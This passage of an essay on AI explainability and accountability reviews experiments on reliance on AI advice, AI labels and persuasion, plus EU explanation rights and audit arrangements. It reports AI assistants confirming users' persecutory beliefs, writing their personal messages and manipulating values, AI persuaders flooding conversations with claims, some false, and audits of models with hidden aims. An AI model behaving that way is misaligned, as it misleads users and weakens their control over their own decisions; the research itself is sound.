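But the change works by adopting the broad reading of "how it works", which includes a system's effects on people, so looking inside the model is not enough to settle these questions. Interpretability supplies one part of the larger study, sometimes an important one, as with an advertisement timed to reach people when they are most depressed. Most of the other evidence comes from contracts, interviews and observation. That evidence goes out of date when a hospital changes its rules or another employer buys the program, even if the model stays the same.

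Much of this evidence doesn't require access to the model's internals. Buijsman discusses proposals for organisations to publish a system's goals, how they translated those goals into technical specifications, how well the system performs, and whether human oversight and complaints procedures work. People could use this information to object to the system as a whole. It would be less helpful to someone who accepted the system but thought it had made a mistake in her case, because she still wouldn't know the reasoning behind its decision.

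Even complete knowledge of the larger system would not determine which freedoms matter most. Prunkl points out that someone has to decide which options are essential to autonomy and which trade-offs between them are acceptable. The hospital might know that its override form takes doctors fifteen minutes and prevents a certain number of careless changes to patients' doses, but it would still have to decide whether preventing those mistakes is worth the loss of control.

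## How explanations affect people's decisions

Cheon wants loan officers to have explanations so that they can accept, change or reject a program's recommendations. Researchers can test whether explanations help people do this. In a typical experiment, people make decisions with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Some see an explanation of the advice, and the researchers compare how often each group follows the advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

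### Reading a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was linear, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's prediction. Some had a version that used two features of each apartment and others had one that used eight, but the two versions made nearly identical predictions.

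In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the numbers in the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without the numbers.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and didn't account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see how much the model added per bathroom corrected it less than people who couldn't, even though they were in a good position to notice the mistake.

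A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the numbers made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment, so in a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the numbers again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

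This is evidence against premise 5, which holds that facts about a system settle whether it respects people's autonomy. People's ability to overrule the model sensibly differed depending on whether they saw the warning, even though the model was the same. However, the participants were online workers with little at stake, and a professional valuer might have done better.

Reading the model did help the researchers, who used its price per bathroom to work out which apartments it would misprice. They were looking for a mistake and had plenty of time, whereas the participants in the first experiment had to price 22 apartments for a flat fee of $2.50.

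People with a model made worse price estimates than people without one for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, but better estimates for ordinary apartments. They would have done even better on the ordinary apartments by copying the model's price. Telling people to trust their own judgement would therefore have improved their estimates for the unusual apartments but worsened them for the rest.

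### Accepting right and wrong advice

Several earlier experiments found that people decide better when an AI system explains its advice. But the systems in those experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. In such a study, an explanation could improve decisions just by making people agree with the AI more often.

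To avoid this problem, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. In the study, 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level, and some saw both of these and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the recommended answer, even when that answer was wrong.

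On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, which had two opposite effects on their overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a woman accepts 72 of the right answers and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 82 cases right. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right answers but corrects only 6 of the wrong ones. She still gets 82 cases right, but she has become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

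Bansal and colleagues found this pattern for the beer reviews and the logic questions. On the book reviews, highlighting words improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to trust it less.

They also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to follow doubtful advice but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of people with these explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. So people can value an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

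Later studies mostly found similar results. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies) that found no significant difference between decisions made with and without explanations of the AI's advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations relied more on the AI when it was right than people who saw feature-based explanations. But when the AI was wrong, the people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

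Bansal and colleagues used systems that are now old, but a recent experiment had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they didn't help people reject wrong advice. People overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

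### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often over-rely on AI because they choose not to spend the time and attention needed to check its advice. If checking an explanation is as much work as solving the problem, accepting the advice may be easier.

We can put this in simple terms. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and anyone who checks its advice always ends up with the right answer. If b is the value of a right answer and c is the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

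0.2 × b > c

A good explanation lowers c. Raising b, by paying people more for right answers, should also make them check more often.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

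In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People could solve a small maze themselves without much trouble, but in a large maze, following a highlighted path is much quicker than finding one yourself.

The researchers then described the path in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze, which gave the same information but was tedious to follow. People who read this description over-relied more than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as those who saw no explanation. In another study, 114 people solved large mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents per maze, and they over-relied less when they could earn 50 cents. By the formula above, checking would be worth 10 cents to them at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

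In a small exploratory study, the explanation showed any part of the path after it hit a wall in bright blue. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. Together they probably saw about 45 wrong suggestions, so by the rule of three the true rate of over-reliance could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The result is still striking because so many other explanations had failed.

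### What an explanation has to make possible

The maze results fit the general argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the advice is right. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But if the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader learns which words mattered but still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

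Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies and looked for cases where people and AI together did better than either alone. People and AI together did better in all five tasks where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the other 24, where people couldn't use the explanation to check the answer, explanations produced no clear benefit of this kind. One of those tasks was choosing a treatment for sepsis, with an explanation that showed how much each of the patient's details had counted toward the AI's answer.

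The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known. It can also be hard to say what a study found. For example, one of their five successes is a quiz experiment that Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier counted among the studies where people working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

Being able to check an answer isn't enough. People could also have checked the highlighted path in the medium-sized mazes, but it didn't clearly reduce over-reliance. The evidence suggests that an explanation protects a person from bad advice when it makes checking the advice much easier than solving the problem alone, and when she has the knowledge, time and motivation to check.

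This condition is fairly well supported for puzzles and factual questions. The maze studies varied the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward, and each had roughly the predicted effect. For medicine and lending, the support is mostly indirect, because explanations that don't allow checking have usually failed there, but we have much less evidence that checkable ones would succeed.

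*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations more in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This correlation doesn't show that looking at evidence made people more independent, since sceptical people may be more likely to look at it.

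The condition suggests that a model like Meditron should explain different kinds of advice differently. If the advice is that two drugs interact, the model could show the doctor the relevant passage of the prescribing guidelines, which she can read in seconds. If the model predicts that a patient will probably live for another year, no passage can confirm that today. Fok and Weld accept that many important decisions are like this, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can know.

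They also argue that for a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its advice. The guideline would help the doctor even if the model had reached that advice some other way. So protecting a doctor from bad advice may not require understanding the model's internals. But a rejected job applicant who wants to contest the decision still needs the real reasons for it.

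Fok and Weld also object that following wrong advice isn't always a mistake. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time, it is sensible for her to follow it whenever she is unsure, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Experiments would count that occasion as over-reliance, though she may have been right to delegate. But she needs to know how accurate the AI is on cases like hers. The people shown the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment didn't know that their model was unreliable in that case.

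### Labelling messages written by AI

People might also protect their own judgement if they knew when an AI system was trying to influence them, so many proposals would require labels on AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested such labels by showing people messages about public policies. Some messages were labelled as written by AI, others as written by a person, and the rest had no label.

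The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label identifying the author of the message, 94.6 per cent believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them.

Other studies of AI labels have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, especially compared with identical arguments attributed to a human expert. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from AI rated the source as less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. A label may therefore lower people's opinion of an author without much reducing the author's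 influence.

### How strongly current systems persuade

How much this matters depends on how persuasive AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

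| Human persuaders | Shift in views compared with an unrelated chat | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still did 4.1 points worse than the AI.

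The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers used instructions and delays to limit the AI to messages of human length and speed, without changing any model's parameters. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation (roughly one every 23 seconds), compared with about 12 when it was restricted. The number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

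Even if each of these claims is easy to check, a person may be unable to keep up in a fast conversation, because each new claim adds to the work.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

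Most of the effect on people's views wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, nor could they detect any effect on a new decision about donating. But people may talk to a chatbot every day, and we can't infer the effect of hundreds of conversations from the effect of one.

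Being persuaded by true and relevant facts is compatible with autonomy. But false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, which is worrying. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so these experiments don't show whether labeling the AI would have made a difference in conversation.

### Autonomy in everyday use

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's agency. It covers six behaviours, including avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Language models write the users' questions and judge the assistants' answers. The assistants gave low to moderate support overall, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. A single score for "respects autonomy" would have hidden this weakness.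 The test doesn't involve real users, so it can't show whether anyone lost control of a decision.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would weaken someone's control, not proof that it did. In some conversations, the assistant enthusiastically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed definite moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

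Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were considerably more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of severe ones. Disempowerment potential also became more common over the period studied.

Researchers found these patterns by studying conversations, just as they found over-reliance by studying decisions. Examining a model's internals might help explain why it flatters a user who believes his neighbours are spying on him, but it wouldn't show whether he then stops speaking to them or has a friend who talks him out of the belief.

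Asking users isn't a reliable substitute either. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Some may have welcomed the help and regretted it later, and others may never have noticed a problem. Training a model to earn high ratings could therefore make it worse at leaving people in charge of their lives, even as its users report being happier with it.

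## Who understands the system and who can act on it

Researchers found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their lives, but the researchers had no say over what those users did next. Premise 6, however, is that someone who understands an AI system can and will act on that understanding.

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a medical model can't switch the model off. The company that sells the model can repair it, but may have known for months that it sometimes recommends twice the safe dose for patients with kidney disease, and put off the repair to avoid delaying the next version.

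### Answering to someone

Floridi and Cowls's principle of explicability covers who is responsible for the way a system works, but people can know who that is without being able to make them do anything. Mark Bovens (2007) gives a more demanding definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition also suits companies and hospitals.

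Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, bad publicity or the end of a career. Bovens includes consequences in the definition because an actor who couldn't face any would only be volunteering information.

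By this definition, a hospital is accountable for its dosing model if a health inspector can make the medical director explain why he uses it, challenge his answer and order him to stop using it, even if she can't read the model's activations.

Publishing everything doesn't make the Meditron developers accountable in this sense. They addressed the public, and a reader who finds a dangerous flaw can't require them to answer. Bovens considers openness a very important prerequisite for accountability because it can give a forum the information it needs. He says it isn't enough, because it doesn't ensure that any particular forum will examine what the actor has disclosed.

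Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, describe ten limitations of transparency, several of which apply to open models. Exposure changes an organisation's behaviour only if it can hurt the organisation, and they observe that the trade in personal data has so far proved stronger than calls for transparency. An organisation can also hide an incriminating record among hundreds of reams of paper by printing and handing over all its records. Openness leaves individuals to make sense of what they see, which takes time, skill and other people to discuss it with. Even a system's full code and data describe it only at one moment, and the system may change later.

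These are good reasons not to treat openness as a substitute for accountability, but openness is still useful. An inspector who suspects a fault in Meditron could ask any competent laboratory to look for it. With a secret model, she would first have to persuade or compel the developer to cooperate.

### Understanding that stays inside a company

Different people need to understand different things about a medical model, and they have different powers.

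| Who | What they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where a fault comes from | Repair or withdraw the model |
| Independent auditor | Whether the developer's claims are true | Report to someone with more power |
| Regulator | How reliable the audit is | Fine the developer or restrict the model |
| Doctor | When the advice is likely to be wrong | Reject the advice |
| Patient | What the advice is based on | Refuse treatment, complain or sue |

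The developer is usually in the best position to understand the model, but also has the most to gain from a favourable account of it. When several explanations of a decision are true, a company can give the most reassuring one. For example, it can tell a woman that she would have got the loan if her income were higher, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she were a man.

Outsiders may learn very little from even a thorough internal audit. In an earlier example, seeing a clean audit result reduced the probability that a model had a hidden aim from 10 per cent to 3.4 per cent, but outsiders see only the company's announcement. Out of 1,000 models, 885 passed and 115 failed. Suppose that half the companies whose models fail announce a clean result anyway, perhaps because they have persuaded themselves that the alarm was false. Companies would then announce clean results for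 about 943 models, of which 65 would have hidden aims (30 that the audit missed and 35 that it caught). The probability of a hidden aim, given the announcement, would therefore be 65/943, or about 6.9 per cent. If every company announced a clean result whatever the audit found, the probability would stay at 10 per cent.

An auditor can close this gap if she sees the results herself and has no stake in them. If the company chooses, pays and can replace her, she may hesitate to report bad news.

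A regulator can check an auditor's work without understanding neural networks. The regulator could have someone plant faults in some copies of a model, give the auditor both faulty and sound copies, and count how many faults the auditor reports. So premise 6 doesn't require one person to have both the understanding and the authority. Bovens describes a similar division of labour in government, where audit offices expose waste but usually can't stop it. They report to a parliament, which puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency. Such an arrangement may work better than relying on any individual, but it fails if any link fails, for instance because the auditor's contract forbids her to tell anyone what she found.

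### Whether an expert's certificate is enough

Some philosophers argue that the people affected by an AI system's decisions must be able to assess the reasons for those decisions, no matter how well experts understand the system. They draw on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds roughly that political power is legitimate only if the people subject to it could reasonably accept the justification for it.

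Buijsman reports Seth Lazar's (2024) version of this argument. AI systems create new relations of power and strengthen old ones, and power needs proper authority and fair procedures even when it produces the best results. For example, a benefits office that uses an opaque program to refuse a claim has power over the claimant's vital interests, so it owes her reasons that she can assess. If nobody can explain the program, the office can tell her only that the program rejected her, which is not such a reason.

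*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replies that the most plausible version of the argument demands only reasons for permitting the AI. A health service could give such reasons for an opaque diagnostic system by publishing evidence that the system finds more cancers than doctors do alone, without explaining each diagnosis. Medicines are already justified this way. Most patients couldn't check the trial statistics, so they rely on an agency that has examined the evidence.

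This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks every citizen must understand every system. But expertise isn't the only reason to rely on the agency. It didn't make the drug, it can withdraw its approval, and the tablets a patient takes next year will contain the same chemical as the ones in the trial. An AI model, by contrast, needs a new assessment whenever its developer changes it significantly.

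A certificate also does little for someone who thinks the system made a mistake in her case. Suppose an approved program decides 50,000 benefit claims a year and gets 98 per cent of them right. A thousand people will receive a wrong decision each year, and the certificate, though accurate, gives none of them grounds for an appeal. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that defendants should have the chance to present evidence even when a court could reach the right result without it. That seems right for benefit claimants as well, and they would need the office's reasons to use that chance.

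So expert certification may be enough to justify using a system, but people also need to know the reasons for individual decisions they may want to challenge.

### The right to an intelligible explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and a dispute over a phone contract led the EU's highest court to say what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic details. According to an Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

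The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, which requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

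The ruling therefore requires understanding, not just disclosure. It also supports redress, since the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision. But it does little to help the customer find out whether the explanation is true. An expert in the Austrian case had recommended that the agency hand over its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the agency's account herself. The Court of Justice didn't adopt that list. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to a court or a supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. She may therefore have to trust a judge who has seen information that she hasn't.

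The EU's AI Act adds another right. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc questions how much this adds to the GDPR, but argues that it can still be useful. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 also covers decisions that an employee makes based on an AI system's output.

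Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, not of the network. A bank might comply by saying that an automated score counted for half and that two missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should also enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. A bank can't provide such an explanation if it doesn't know how its network handles ethnicity.

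The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Software that advises doctors on treatment usually comes under the Act's rules for regulated products instead, so a patient whose doctor followed Meditron's advice might not have this right.

### Duties that have moved to 2027 and 2028

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. They require developers to test and document their systems, and the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations. This understanding is practical, and concerns how the system behaves in use more than how it works internally.

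Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have delayed many of these duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Many older systems may never have to comply, because the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally exempts systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

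The delay's effect on the right to an explanation is unclear. Article 86 is in a chapter not listed in the delay, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain. The GDPR right doesn't depend on that classification, so the Austrian customer would still have it.

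### Powers over the developers of general-purpose models

The delay doesn't cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include the large language models behind most chatbots. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that enforcement began a year later. The European Commission can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts. It can also fine the developer and order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

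This comes close to accountability as Bovens defines it, because the developer must answer to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The Commission's powers concern disclosure and testing. They don't require anyone to understand how a model computes its answers, and they don't provide compensation to people the model has harmed.

Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits starting in 2028. An audit requires a company to disclose evidence to an outsider, but the auditor needn't examine a model's internals or even run the model. An auditor with narrow instructions might check only that the company followed its own procedures. An audit also doesn't provide redress, though someone suing the company might be able to use its findings.

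In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their organisations, which goes beyond what the law requires. These evaluators might see a failed test for themselves, which could greatly narrow the gap between what a company knows and what it announces.

Bovens allows that an organisation can impose an obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit, so a company's promise to let outside evaluators examine its models can create accountability. Whether it does depends on what the evaluators are allowed to do. If they can examine a model's activations and training records before release, and publish their conclusions without the company's approval, they can question and judge the company, which may face bad publicity as a result. If they see only what the company selects and have signed a confidentiality agreement, their involvement makes the company's claims more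 believable without adding evidence for them.

The White House accord of 2026 is also voluntary. Companies that break it may face criticism, and perhaps the threat of stricter laws, but they face no legal penalty for the breach. Neither the accord nor the promise of embedded evaluators gives a patient or borrower a claim she could take to court.

### Putting mistakes right

People can often correct a mistake without fully understanding its cause. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. People could guess that the moon's shape and colour were responsible without tracing the computation. Ananny and Crawford discuss a harder case, in which a Google photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had complete access to the system but couldn't say exactly where the fault was. Google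 stopped the app from using the label, which prevented that insult but didn't fix its cause.

Explanations can allow better repairs, but Buijsman is cautious about how much they would help in practice, because engineers have few ways to change a network's behaviour other than retraining it. Researchers can now alter particular parts of some networks, but the changes don't always have the intended effects.

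Accountability can also change who suffers from a lack of understanding. Buijsman discusses a proposal by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer to let people suggest a different rule for cases like theirs and test it against the system's rule. He objects that nobody knows exactly what rule an opaque system uses. That is a real difficulty, but a court could count it against the organisation. If a bank can't say why it refused Steve a loan, the court could order a person to reconsider his application. The bank would then have a reason to find out how its model works or to stop using it for such decisions.

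The prospect of consequences also makes it more likely that people who understand a fault will act on it. Suppose it costs a company c to repair a dangerous fault, and the company would have to pay L in compensation if a court held it responsible. If q is the probability of that happening, the repair saves the company money when

q × L > c

Suppose repairing a fault costs €1 million and compensating victims costs €20 million. A company that expects to be held responsible 3 per cent of the time has an expected loss of €0.6 million, so it might leave the fault alone. At 10 per cent the expected loss is €2 million, so the repair is worthwhile. Good explanations, even incomplete ones, make it easier for victims to prove what happened, which raises the probability that the company is held responsible.

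This incentive is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company is worth €1 billion and its system has a 1 per cent chance of doing €100 billion of damage, the expected damage is €1 billion but the company's expected payment is at most €10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend more than €10 million on prevention, although everyone else would be better off if it spent far more.

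Redress also comes after the harm. The Austrian customer could still get a phone contract, and a court can order a bank to reconsider a loan. But redress can't help a patient who dies from a double dose, though her family may receive money. When harm can't be undone, people need good evidence about the system before they use it. A company's readiness to accept the consequences suggests that it believes its system is safe, but this is only weak evidence because the company may be wrong.
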